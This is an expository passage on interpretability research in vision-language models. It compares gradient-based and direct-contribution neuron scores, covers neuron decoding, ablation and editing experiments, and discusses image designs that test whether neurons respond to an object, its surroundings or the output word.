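The right-hand side is the score that Schwettmann and colleagues give each neuron. It is high when the neuron is strongly active and a small change in its activity would change the token's score a lot. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient ∂y/∂z for all neurons at once. The gradient accounts for how later layers use the neuron's contribution, but the formula assumes that the token's score changes linearly with the neuron's activity, and they call this formula a rough heuristic.

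Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, avoid gradients. They look only at the last position in the input, where the decoder produces its next token. The final running vector there is the sum of the starting vector and everything that each layer added. A token's score is the match between this sum and the token's own vector u, and the match with a sum equals the sum of the matches. The score therefore splits into separate parts:

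y = (starting vector · u) + (attention outputs · u) + Σ aᵢ (wᵢ · u)

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢ is the vector of its output weights, and the sum runs over the neurons of all layers. Pan and colleagues use the term aᵢ (wᵢ · u) as the neuron's contribution score. The split is exact except that they leave out the model's final rescaling. But the term covers only the direct effect described at the start, not any effect the neuron has through later layers.

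The decoders in the study belong to the Llama family, whose neurons have gates, but the printed formula has none. In a gated neuron, aᵢ must include the second factor, which can be negative. Following the printed formula literally would therefore sometimes make a neuron appear to raise a word's score when it actually lowers it.

The two scores can give completely different results for the same neurons. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, neuron A is in an early layer and detects steeples, and neuron B is in the last layer.

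| | Neuron A (early layer) | Neuron B (last layer) |
|---|---|---|
| z at a patch showing the church | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient of the "church" score at that patch | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Score from the gradient** | **0.6** | **0** |
| Activation at the last position | 0 | 2 |
| Match between output weights and "church" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Direct score** | **0** | **1.2** |

Neurons A and B both helped to produce "church", but each scores zero on one measure. Neuron A's direct score is zero because it is inactive at the last position, even though attention has already carried its contribution there. Neuron B's gradient at the patch is zero because no later attention layer can move its output from the patch to the position where the word will appear.

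Real neurons follow the same pattern. Schwettmann and colleagues, who used the gradient score, found most of their neurons in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, while Pan and colleagues, who used the direct score, found theirs mostly in the upper layers. The two groups studied different models, but Pan and colleagues also ran the gradient score on theirs. For a photograph of a church, it picked neurons in layers 9, 20 and 24 of LLaVA's 40, while the direct score picked neurons in layers 31, 34 and 39 (counting from 0). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) compares early neurons to sensory neurons, and late ones, which promote or suppress the next token, to motor neurons. So the gradient score probably favours neurons that process the picture, and the direct score those that help produce the word.

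### Decoding the output weights

To decode a neuron, the researchers treat its output weights as the final running vector and compare them with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one neuron in layer 12 of GPT-J, the closest matches include "swimming", "swim", "fishes" and "water", and Schwettmann and colleagues found it most active at patches of water in a wide range of scenes. For another, in layer 14, they include "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

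Decoding assumes that a direction means the same in layer 5 as at the end of the model, which is often false. Schwettmann and colleagues called a neuron interpretable if at least seven of its top ten tokens were English dictionary words of three or more letters, so a neuron that favoured the word for "church" in ten languages would not count. Half of their high-scoring neurons met this criterion. The others decode to word fragments, punctuation or computer code, and may act mainly through later layers.

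Some of these neurons contribute to words on very different subjects. The supplement lists the top 20 neurons for each of seven pictures, and one neuron in layer 9, which decodes to "lihood", "/**" and "Advertisements", appears for five of them. The other neurons on those lists decode to subjects as different as tennis, food and rivers. A neuron can therefore score highly for a word without being specifically related to it.

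### A decoder that had never seen an image

Schwettmann and colleagues gave image patches, followed by the words "A picture of", to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and let it complete the caption. They scored neurons for the first noun of each caption, because later nouns depend more on the words already written.

They first checked whether the linear layer between the image encoder and GPT-J was already turning image patches into words, which would leave the neurons nothing to translate. For 1,000 COCO photographs, they looked up the tokens closest to the patch vectors. For a picture of a snowboarder, these included "vanilla", "Heritage" and "Nelson". They then used CLIP to score how well the tokens fitted the pictures. Tokens from real patches averaged 19.17, about the same as tokens from random vectors (19.22) and well below nouns from human captions (27.89). The patch vectors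 must contain information about the picture, since GPT-J's captions are good, but that information doesn't match the vocabulary. The translation into words seems to happen inside GPT-J.

The neurons' decoded tokens fit the pictures, though modestly. Schwettmann and colleagues compared them with human captions using BERTScore, which measures how similar a language model's vectors are for the words in two texts. The tokens scored 0.385, against 0.363 for random pairs of pictures and neurons. The model's full captions scored 0.525, but a list of words can't be expected to resemble a sentence. On the CLIP measure, the tokens scored almost as high as the captions, 23.43 against 23.62, while random pairs scored 21.74.

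Neither measure separates a concept from its context, because a related word such as "religious" also fits a photograph of a church. Many of the decoded word lists look like topics. For one picture, the top-scoring neuron's list includes "upstairs", "homeowners" and "apartments", and the second neuron's list includes "meals", "dinner" and "cuisine".

Where a neuron is active in the picture is more informative. For 12 object categories, the researchers marked the area covered by the top 5% of a neuron's activations and compared it with a hand-drawn outline of the object. They scored the overlap by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered together. In all 12 categories, the top neurons overlapped with the object more than random neurons from the same layers did. This counts against the context hypothesis, since a neuron for European villages should also be active at the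 houses around the church.

Random neurons are a weak baseline, however, because any neuron that responds to things in the foreground would probably score higher. The overlaps for individual neurons in the supplement range from 0.06 to 0.68, and part of that range may come from the method. If the top 5% is taken from each picture separately, the marked area is always 5% of the picture, so its overlap with an object that fills a quarter of the picture can't exceed 0.2.

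Schwettmann and colleagues also checked whether the neurons stay inactive when the object is absent. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they took the 20 interpretable neurons that most often scored highly on training photographs, then measured their activation on new photographs from all ten classes. Each group was most active on photographs of its own class. The activation measurement doesn't use the caption or the score, so the selection can't produce this result by itself. But photographs of one class also tend to share a setting, so a neuron that responds to the setting could also pass this test.

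### The church neurons

Pan and colleagues studied LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, three models that people use to answer questions about pictures. They had each model describe 1,000 photographs from a collection of captioned Flickr pictures "in few words", then scored how much each neuron contributed to each noun in the descriptions. All three models used the word "church" for a photograph of a church in the snow. The table lists the three neurons in each model that contributed most to that word, with the tokens each neuron promotes. It omits most word fragments and any repeats that differ only in capital letters.

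| Model | Layer | Tokens favoured |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 31 | church, churches, Kirche, Kirchen |
| LLaVA | 34 | religious, religion, Catholic |
| LLaVA | 39 | Church, Luther, Bishop, Orth |
| InstructBLIP | 29 | church, churches, Kirche, Kirchen |
| InstructBLIP | 27 | Christ, Christians |
| InstructBLIP | 21 | church, церков, churches, Religion |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25 | faith, religion, religious |
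| mPLUG-Owl2 | 29 | church, churches, Kirche, chiesa |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 31 | religious, prayer, spiritual, pray |

Each model has a neuron that makes the word for "church" more likely in more than one language: German "Kirche", Italian "chiesa", or the beginning of the Russian word. The captions were in English, so the researchers did not pick these neurons for their effect on "Kirche". The concept hypothesis predicts this effect, whereas a neuron for village scenes should make "Kirche" only slightly more likely, along with words for houses and squares.

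The other neurons seem tied to broader topics. "Luther", "Bishop" and "Orth" (presumably the start of "Orthodox") relate to Christianity as an institution, and a neuron for "faith" and "prayer" could well fire at a mosque. In mPLUG-Owl2, two of the top three neurons are broad in this way. Several neurons therefore seem to contribute to the word "church" in the caption, some specific to churches and others that would help with any religious subject, so it is misleading to ask whether a single "church neuron" responds to a concept or a context.

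The multilingual lists are weaker evidence for a concept than they seem, because they may reflect which words have similar vectors more than what the neuron detects. A decoder trained on several languages may give "church" and "Kirche" similar vectors, and any neuron whose output weights point towards "church" will then make "Kirche" more likely too. One could check this by comparing the neuron's list with the tokens whose vectors lie closest to that of "church". Either way, the neuron makes both words more likely, so its effect isn't limited to the English spelling.

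For the same photograph, one of the gradient score's top three neurons for "church" in mPLUG-Owl2 decodes to "snow", "ice" and "winter". Churches have no special connection with snow, so the neuron probably contributed because of what else was in the picture. It could have made "church" more likely by changing what later layers did, an effect that the gradient score includes but decoding doesn't show.

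### Neurons for pieces of words

Both methods score one token at a time, but decoders split many nouns into several tokens. Pan and colleagues use the first token to stand for the whole noun. For "toy" this is apparently "to", and LLaVA's top neuron for "toy" promotes "to", "To" and "TO". Another of its top five neurons for "toy" promotes "to", "into" and the Chinese "到", which can mean "to". Like the church neurons, this second neuron covers two languages, but "to" is a preposition, which no photograph can show. Translations are therefore not enough to show that a neuron represents something visible.

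InstructBLIP described one photograph as a pitcher plant, a carnivorous plant with jug-shaped leaves. The neuron that contributed most to "pitcher" favours "pitch", "itch" and "baseball", and it contributed about eight times as much as the next neuron. Nothing about the plant suggests baseball, so the neuron seems to be involved because the model was about to write "pitcher", as the output-word hypothesis predicts. CLIP's neuron for Philadelphia and Philip shows a similar overlap in spelling, but here the shared letters are in the model's answer.

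Spelling also explains why some neurons turn up for unrelated things. In LLaVA, "fence" in one photograph and "fists" in another share three of their top four neurons, probably because the decoder starts both words with the token "f". One of the three promotes the tokens "1", "(" and a line break, and is also a top neuron for "dirt" and "toy". It was the most active neuron at the last position for the church photograph. The score multiplies activation by match, so a very large activation can make up for a very poor match.

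(Some rows in the appendix of examples must be mistakes. For a photograph of a motorcycle, the neurons listed for InstructBLIP are the same as LLaVA's, including several in layers that InstructBLIP's decoder doesn't have.)

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, avoid the one-token limit by comparing activations with and without the object in the picture. They also tested both earlier scores on newer models. For "kite" in LLaVA-NeXT, the neuron ranked highest by the direct score favours "k" and "children", and the one ranked highest by the gradient score favours "flag".

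### Results that the selection guarantees

Pan and colleagues report that tokens decoded from neurons chosen by their direct score match the nouns in the captions much better than tokens from neurons chosen by gradient. The BERTScores were 0.794 against 0.652 in LLaVA and 0.726 against 0.339 in InstructBLIP. But the direct score depends partly on the match between a neuron's output weights and the noun, so it picks neurons whose decoded tokens include the noun, which also raises their BERTScore. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaVA-NeXT and kept only neurons that decode to real words, the gap shrank, with scores of 0.549 and 0.533.

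The test of specificity has a similar problem. Pan and colleagues took the top neuron for each picture and compared its contribution to related tokens with its contribution to random ones:

| Model | Most related token | Random token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 3.549 | 0.018 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.504 | 0.005 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 1.949 | 0.002 |

The gaps are enormous, but "related" here means the tokens that the neuron contributes to most. A neuron with random output weights would also contribute more to its top token than to one drawn at random. The researchers also give averages over the top 10 and top 50 related tokens. In all three models the top-50 average is a fifth of the top-10 average, which is what one would get by adding up the values for ten tokens and dividing by 50, so the top-50 figures are probably wrong.

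Another of their tests compares nouns within one caption. For a photograph of a hotel lobby, they took LLaVA's top neuron for each noun and scored it on all the others. With scores scaled so that the highest in the picture is 1, the neuron for "desk" scored 1.00 on its own noun and no more than 0.01 on "angels", "hotel", "lobby" or "plant". This result doesn't follow from the definition of "related", but it has two possible explanations. The neuron might be inactive when the model generates "hotel", or it might be fully active but have output weights that contribute nothing to "hotel". Only the first would show that the neuron responds selectively, and its activations alone would be enough to tell which explanation is right.

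An exception came from another photograph, which LLaVA described as showing a man with a keyboard on his lap, in front of a computer. The top neuron for "lap" scored 0.25 on "lap" but also 0.17 on "computer" and 0.07 on "keyboard", although laps and computers have little in common apart from the word "laptop".

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a measure for sparse features in text models that distinguishes the tokens a feature responds to from the tokens it promotes. It counts how many of the tokens that activate the feature most are also among those it promotes. For a neuron that promotes "church" and "Kirche", the equivalent would be to find the pictures in a large collection that activate it most and count how many show churches.

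### Where the neurons are active, and in how many pictures

Pan and colleagues chose their neurons at the last position of the input, without looking at the image patches, so their maps of where those neurons are active in the image are evidence that doesn't depend on the selection. In LLaVA, the neurons for "hat" were most active at a man's yellow hat, and those for "man" at the man. The appendix has similar maps for an owl, beer bottles and a lake. They couldn't draw such maps for the other two models because the image vectors in those models don't form a square grid.

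A neuron that only helps produce the next word has no obvious reason to be active at a hat many positions earlier, so this activity is the study's best evidence that the same neurons respond to an object and promote its name. However, the maps are selected examples. In one photograph that Wang and colleagues show, the activity of the "chair" neurons chosen by their own method overlapped with the chair by 0.52, compared with 0.31 for neurons chosen by the direct score and 0.34 for those chosen by gradient.

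The maps are also consistent with a mixed explanation. Earlier neurons may have moved the running vector at the hat patches towards "hat" before the upper layers process it. A late neuron that detects this direction would then be active both at the patches and just before the word, without itself responding to anything visual. In that case, the concept is recognised in the early layers, which the gradient score covers, and the late neuron responds to a word being prepared for output.

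Pan and colleagues also tested whether different pictures of the same thing involve the same neurons. For each of 12 nouns, such as "dog", "beach" and "house", they took five photographs and found the top 100 neurons for the noun in each. More than 20% of the neurons were common to all five pictures in LLaVA, and mostly more than 40% in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. Neurons chosen by gradient overlapped less, mostly under 10% in LLaVA, under 30% in InstructBLIP and under 20% in mPLUG-Owl2. Chance would produce almost no overlap, so these neurons were not selected because of the peculiarities of a single photograph.

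But all five captions contain the same noun, and a neuron's output weights never change, so a neuron that responds only to the upcoming word "dog" would also be common to all five pictures. A second test has the same problem. When the researchers shuffled the order of the image vectors before the decoder received them, the top neurons hardly changed, but the captions hardly changed either, so the neurons could still have been responding to the upcoming word.

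Separating the two explanations requires tests in which only the object or only the word is present. One could show LLaVA the church in the snow and ask only for the colour of the sky. A neuron for the concept should still be active at the church, although the answer is "blue". One could also ask, without any picture, what Christians call the building where they worship. A neuron for the output word should be active just before the model produces "church". The church neurons might well pass both tests, which would mean they respond to both the concept and its name.

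### Removing the neurons

Schwettmann and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of the top-scoring neurons for a caption's first noun, up to 6,400, or 1.4% of GPT-J's total. Switching off all 6,400 reduced the noun's probability by 80% on average, while switching off as many random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The researchers had chosen neurons that seemed to raise the probability of that word for that picture, so a fall was expected. The result confirms that the approximation used to score the neurons works, but it doesn't show whether they respond to the concept, the context or the output word, because all three kinds of neuron would have produced the same fall.

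The captions that the model wrote afterwards say more about what was lost. One photograph began with the caption "the facade of the cathedral". These are the captions after removal:

| Neurons removed | Top-scoring neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | the facade of the church | the facade of the cathedral |
| 200 | the facade | the facade of the cathedral |
| 800 | the exterior of the church | the facade of the cathedral |
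| 1,600 | the dome | the facade of the cathedral |
| 6,400 | the exterior | the facade |

The researchers scored the neurons for "facade" because it is the first noun. After they removed the first 50 neurons, "facade" remained but "cathedral" became "church". These neurons evidently contributed to more than the word used to select them, perhaps because they respond to something visual that both words depend on. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the neurons only help produce a particular word.

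Other captions first changed to describe something similar. Removing 100 neurons turned "A dog with a cat" into "a lion and a zebra", and removing 3,200 turned it into "a tiger". Removing only 50 turned "A man surfing on a wave" into "a man in a kayak on a lake". The removed neurons seem to have carried the details, while the rest of the model still supplied the general subject. With enough neurons removed, captions lost the general subject too, and one about a cake became "the day".

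A stricter test is to switch neurons off and measure the effect on pictures that weren't used to choose them. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) ranked neurons on one set of COCO photographs and measured the accuracy of answers about another. One of their rankings used a direct score similar to that of Pan and colleagues. Switching off the top 1% of neurons by this score lowered accuracy by 7.4% of its original value in LLaVA-1.5 and 9.8% in Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.9% and 2.5% for random neurons. So neurons that contribute to the right answer on some pictures also affect accuracy on others, though the effect is small.

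Their own method caused much larger falls, of 27.3% and 36.5%. It first finds the attention heads that matter most for the task, then disrupts each of them and looks for neurons whose direct contribution to the answer shrinks. This favours neurons that depend on information from elsewhere in the input, including the picture, over neurons that push towards an answer regardless of it. The figures for the direct score may also be low because a ranking over thousands of questions will favour neurons that raise common answers such as "yes", and may miss a neuron that matters only for churches.

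### Noise and edits

Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for one noun, rather than removing the neurons, and had LLaVA describe the picture again. In the caption "a man hanging from a tree branch while wearing a hat", noise in the neurons for "man" changed "a man" to "a person", and noise in those for "hat" removed the hat. For a photograph of a tree, noise in the neurons for "branches" turned the caption into strings of nonsense. Noise in five randomly chosen neurons did not change the captions.

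The comparison with random neurons is unfair because a neuron multiplies its output weights by its activation, and most random neurons are nearly silent. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 for each of LLaVA's 5,120 entries, which makes a noise vector with a length of about 36. An active neuron adds a multiple of this vector to the running vector, but most random neurons add very little of it. Five equally active neurons unrelated to the noun would have been a better control, and might have done as much harm. The nonsense about branches looks more like general damage than the loss of a concept.

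The researchers' edits are more precise. To replace "cat" with "monkey", they look for a small change to a neuron's output weights w that minimises

a (w′ · u_cat − w′ · u_monkey) + β‖w′ − w‖

where w′ holds the new weights and a is the neuron's activation. The first term falls as the neuron comes to favour "monkey" over "cat", and the second keeps the change small. After they edited the top neurons in this way, LLaVA's caption "a white cat sleeping in a tree" became "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". With "iPhone" as the target, the model wrote of a white iPhone lying on a tree stump, so the rest of the sentence adapted to the new noun. The results depend on the details of the procedure. With "clock" as the target, the published version has a white clock sitting on a tree stump, whereas the 2023 preprint by Pan, Cao and colleagues has a garbled caption with three clocks in it.

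The edits also carried over to other pictures. Using a photograph of a bird on a beach, the researchers edited LLaVA to say "cat" instead of "bird". The edited LLaVA then described a pigeon in a puddle as a cat, but its caption for a river without birds stayed the same. So the edited neurons must contribute when LLaVA is about to mention a bird, but contribute little when it describes a river.

The edit doesn't change what the neurons detect, because it leaves their input weights alone. An invented neuron might have an activation of 2 for a picture of a cat, and output weights that match "cat" at 0.6 and "monkey" at 0.1. If an edit swapped the two matches, the neuron would add 1.2 to "monkey" and 0.2 to "cat", but its activation for the picture would still be 2. The successful edits show that these neurons strongly influence which word LLaVA writes. But the edits would work just as well on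 a neuron that responds to cats as on one that responds when the word "cat" is about to be written, so their success doesn't show which kind these neurons are. The pigeon doesn't help to tell the two apart either, since LLaVA had called it a bird before the edit.

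## Image pairs that separate an object from its surroundings

Church photographs usually also show a steeple, a graveyard or a village, any of which could activate a neuron. Suppose that in some collection 95% of the church photographs show a village, as do 5% of the other photographs. A neuron that responds only to villages will fire for 95% of the church photographs and 5% of the others, so it will look like a good church detector. To correct this mistake, researchers need pictures of churches without villages and villages without churches, because a larger collection with the same proportions would produce the same result.

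### A two-by-two design

The obvious experiment is to show pictures with and without a church, and with and without a village, and record a neuron's activation for all four combinations. In the table, the pictures without a village show a desert, as an example of unusual surroundings for a church. The activations are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10, and none of the pictures contains lettering.

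| Hypothesis | Church in a village | Church in a desert | Village, no church | Desert, no church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept: church | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Context: village | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Church and village together | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Written word "church" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output word "church" | 10 if the answer names it | 10 if the answer names it | 10 only if the model wrongly reports a church | 0 |

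Real neurons will probably fall between these patterns, so it helps to summarise the four activations. With CV for the church in the village, CD for the church in the desert, and V and D for the village and desert alone:

effect of the church = ½ · [(CV − V) + (CD − D)]

effect of the village = ½ · [(CV − CD) + (V − D)]

interaction = CV − CD − V + D

The interaction is zero if adding the church raises the activation by the same amount in both places. Here are two more invented neurons:

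| | CV | CD | V | D | Effect of church | Effect of village | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron Q | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Neuron P responds to churches and, less strongly, to villages. Neuron Q responds strongly only when an image contains both. Its response falls from 9 to 1 if the experimenter either removes the church or changes the background. An experimenter who tested only the first change would call Q a church neuron, and one who tested only the second would call it a village neuron. Each would have to test the other change as well to find the mistake.

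### Removing the object

Wang and colleagues compared how neurons in two language decoders respond to pictures with and without an object. They studied LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons, and Janus-Pro 7B, which has about 330,000 and can also generate images. Their concepts were the 80 object categories of COCO, and for each one they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures from ordinary photo captions that mention the object.

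Generated pictures have a practical advantage, because the generator's own attention shows which parts of a picture the word "dog" influenced most. The researchers divided the patches into two groups by this influence and replaced the high-influence group with random noise. They did this before the first transformer layer of the image encoder, so attention had no chance to copy information about the dog to neighbouring patches. The model then captioned both versions. Each neuron's score is

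Δ = (average activation over the original caption's tokens) − (average activation over the altered caption's tokens)

The formula doesn't use any particular output token, so the method works for names that the decoder splits into several tokens, such as "fire hydrant". It can also find neurons that favour related words instead of the name. For "traffic light", LLaVA-NeXT's top three neurons favour "sign", "exit" and a list of colours. For "kite", its top neuron favours "flight", "flying" and "fly". That neuron might also respond to birds and aeroplanes, but the method doesn't test this.

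A neuron that responds only to a village should score about zero, since the village is in both images. The comparison is therefore much better evidence against the context hypothesis than a set of top images. But it doesn't rule out the output-word hypothesis, because removing the object also changes the caption. In one example, "a dog swimming in the water" became "water with ripples". A neuron that fires whenever the model writes "dog" would get a positive score, and so would one that fires for "swimming".

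Averaging over the caption reduces this problem somewhat. In a 12-token caption, a neuron whose activation is 12 at the token "dog" and 0 elsewhere scores 1, while a neuron that stays at 2 throughout scores 2. Still, the team keeps hundreds of neurons per concept, so some may well be output-word neurons. A simple remedy would be to feed the model the same caption in both runs, so that only the picture differs.

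The noise may also leave traces. It doesn't look like any natural background, and the noisy area roughly follows the dog's outline. The ripples in the altered caption may also be a trace of the swimming dog. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the generator's attention maps can put the noise in the wrong place. As a check, they scattered the same amount of noise at random and measured how well CLIP matched the pictures to words. Scattered noise barely changed the match, while noise on the object weakened the match with its name and preserved or improved the match with other things in the caption. This shows that noise on the object removes the right information, but scattered noise has no dog-shaped outline, and the researchers don't report which neurons it affects.

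The neurons found this way fit their concepts slightly better than those found with the two earlier scores. In LLaVA-NeXT, the BERTScore between decoded tokens and the concept's name was 0.560, which is 0.011 higher than with the direct score. In Janus-Pro the difference was only 0.004, and the gradient score did best on another similarity measure. The new method's advantage was clearer in maps of where the neurons are active. For eight kinds of object, with 20 COCO photographs each, the activity overlapped more with the object's outline. However, each map combines hundreds of neurons, so it can't show whether a particular neuron responds to the chair or to the dining room.

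### Several neurons for one concept

Wang and colleagues describe each concept, such as "dog", by a fuzzy set of neurons rather than a single neuron. Neurons can belong to the set to different degrees. For each picture, they list the 100 neurons with the highest Δ. They then calculate c, the share of pictures in which a neuron is listed, and s, the square root of its average Δ in those pictures. The neuron's degree of membership is c times s, rescaled so that the values for all listed neurons run from 0 to 1.

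In an invented example, a neuron that is listed for 160 of 200 pictures with an average Δ of 4 has a product of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A neuron that is listed for 20 pictures with an average Δ of 9 has a product of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If the products run from 0.1 to 2.0, the memberships are 0.79 and 0.11. Consistency affects the result more than strength here, which helps to exclude neurons that respond to a quirk of a few pictures.

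The team keeps the top fifth of the memberships, which leaves an average of 601 neurons per concept in LLaVA-NeXT and 847 in Janus-Pro. One neuron can belong to several sets. Neuron rankings are similar for concepts in the same COCO group, such as two animals, but not for concepts in different groups. The similarity within a group could reflect shared meaning or shared surroundings, since forks and spoons are both cutlery and both lie on tables. Comparing forks with dining tables would be a better test, because they share a setting but belong to different groups. Belonging to the same set doesn't show that neurons work together, since the method scores each neuron separately.

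To test whether the sets are useful, the researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by 1 + λ · μ while the model answered questions about pictures. μ is the neuron's membership in the set for an object in the picture, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. They built similar sets for question words such as "what" and "how many". The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two collections of questions.

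| | COCO-QA | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, unchanged | 64.51 | 58.85 |
| Object neurons amplified | 64.59 | 58.92 |
| Object and question-word neurons amplified | 64.74 | 59.06 |
| Janus-Pro, unchanged | 55.01 | 51.80 |
| Object neurons amplified | 55.10 | 51.95 |
| Object and question-word neurons amplified | 55.12 | 51.98 |

These gains are tiny, at most 0.23 percentage points. They also don't show whether a neuron responds to an object or its surroundings, because amplifying a neuron that responds to bedrooms could improve an answer about a bed.

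### Keeping the object and hiding the rest

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, did the reverse by keeping one object and painting everything else grey. They used 2,392 objects from 1,004 photographs of eight kinds of scene, including kitchens, bathrooms, forests and coasts. In separate questions, they asked two models to choose the scene from the eight options, choose between indoors and outdoors, and name the object from a list of eight.

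| Correct answers | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene, full picture | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Scene, object only | 58.6% | 53.4% |
| Scene, object only, any scene where the object occurs | 85.5% | 84.7% |
| Indoors or outdoors, object only | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| Scene, object only, object misnamed | 41.8% | 31.0% |
| Indoors or outdoors, object only, object misnamed | 88.7% | 67.1% |

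Guessing would give 12.5% for the scene and 50% for indoors or outdoors. So the models can infer a good deal about an object's usual surroundings from the object alone, even when they pick the wrong name for it. Each wrong name on the list belonged to an object typical of another scene, so a model that inferred the scene from the wrong name would usually get the scene wrong too. Vilas and colleagues conclude that information about the scene reaches the answer partly by a route separate from recognizing the object. But a forced choice can hide partial recognition, because a model that fails to choose "stove" over another name on the list may still have detected most of a stove's distinguishing features.

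The two-by-two design is harder to interpret if the model infers surroundings from an object. For example, a stove on a grey background could make a kitchen neuron fire although no kitchen is visible. A stove on a beach is a different test because the beach gives the model evidence against a kitchen. A neuron that fires for the stove on grey but not for the stove on the beach would be a good candidate for a context neuron.

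Vilas and colleagues also compared the models' internal vectors at the object's patches with and without the background. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL, so the background changes how both models represent the object. The vectors changed less when the models answered correctly, and this held after the researchers accounted for the object's size.

They then compared the image patches with the output vectors for the scene labels, and averaged the three best matches with the correct label. This average predicted whether the model would name the scene correctly. In random pairs of one correctly and one incorrectly answered picture, it was higher for the correct one 67% of the time in LLaVA's first layer and about 81% at its peak. The figures for InternVL were 63% and 79%. Differences between labels may explain part of this, since outdoor scenes were easier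 and their names may also match patches better in general. For the labels "indoor" and "outdoor", the average was not a useful predictor in most of LLaVA's layers, but in InternVL the figure reached 85% in layers 25 to 28.

The analysis covers whole vectors and the directions of particular words, not single neurons. A cosine of 0.57 could result from a few neurons that stop responding when the background is removed, or from small changes in thousands of them.

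### When the surroundings suggest an object

Models also infer objects from their surroundings. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) replaced objects in COCO photographs with others that fitted the scene well, moderately or badly, such as a large piece of ham in place of an office laptop. Averaged over several models, accuracy at naming the object was about 80% for the original, 50% for replacements that fitted well and 40% for those that fitted moderately or badly. The drop from 50% to 40% is a better measure of the effect of context than the drop from 80% to 50%, because the replacements may also be harder to name than the originals.

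When the researchers blurred the target with moderate noise, accuracy fell to about 50% for the original object and nearly to zero for the replacements. The models seem to have named objects that fit the scene instead. Digital editing might make the inserted objects easier to spot, but context also affected one of the models on a collection of real photographs with misplaced objects. *COOCo* measures the models' answers and attention, not the activity of individual neurons.

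One possible explanation is that some things often occur together in the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" to questions about such things, whether or not both are present. Pasting a small object into a photograph also reduced CLIP's accuracy on the main object by up to 10% when the two rarely occur together. According to *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), CLIP can give an object's name a score above zero even when the picture contains only the background.

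The closest evidence for individual units comes from *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on LLaVA-1.5's image encoder and looked at features behind false answers. One photograph shows a player swinging a racket on a clay court, with no ball. LLaVA reported a ball near the racket, and a feature labelled "tennis ball" was active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, LLaVA correctly answered that there was no ball. They found the same pattern with a "fork" feature and an image of a table with cake and fruit but no fork.

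Lyu and colleagues call these activations abnormal, which assumes that the labels are right. The feature might respond to tennis in general, and the images that activate it most would still be full of tennis balls. A photograph of a tennis ball in a dog's mouth would help show whether the feature responds to the ball or to tennis. The researchers chose these pictures because the model got them wrong, so the examples can't show how often such features respond to surroundings alone.

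### Swapped backgrounds

Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, seems well suited to testing whether a neuron responds to an object or its surroundings. It includes land birds and water birds on both backgrounds, but 95% of the training images show a bird on its usual background (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026).

Joseph and colleagues used Waterbirds to look for background features in CLIP. They selected sparse features that were more active on one kind of background, switched them off, and measured how well CLIP told land birds from water birds. Accuracy on the hardest pairing of bird and background rose from 22.4% to at most 24.6%, or to 36.6% when they allowed accuracy on the other pairings to fall by up to 4%. Applying the same procedure to the entries of CLIP's running vector brought no improvement in any layer.

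The feature selection has the same problem as ordinary photographs, because bird and background usually appear together. If the training images contain equal numbers of water birds and land birds, with 95% of each on their usual background, a feature that fires at 1 for water birds and ignores the background will average 0.95 on water and 0.05 on land, almost exactly like a feature for water. Choosing the threshold by accuracy on other images should discard some of these features, since switching them off would lower accuracy. Comparing the same bird on both backgrounds would separate the two kinds of feature more cleanly. *Inference Dynamics* describes pairs of images in which only the background changes and the bird keeps its position, size and outline.

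The failure with the original entries is also ambiguous. The researchers tried many thresholds and kept the best result, so "no change" may mean only that no selection helped, or that the best selection was empty. Some of the entries may still respond to backgrounds.

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues automated this kind of experiment for single neurons. In their system, MAIA, GPT-4V writes programs that generate or edit pictures and record a neuron's activation, then revises its hypothesis. MAIA can test one object in different settings, such as a bow tie on a pet and on a child. The researchers also built artificial neurons with known behaviour, including some that respond to a dog only if there is a leash, much like neuron Q.

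MAIA described 100 units from CLIP's image encoder, but the test of those descriptions was easy to pass. For a label such as "intricate masks", another model proposed pictures of masks and neutral pictures, such as a red bus or a field of flowers. A neuron that responds to villages could pass with the label "church", because generated pictures of churches often include villages, unlike pictures of red buses. The image editor also sometimes failed to remove objects, so the researchers had MAIA request replacements instead.

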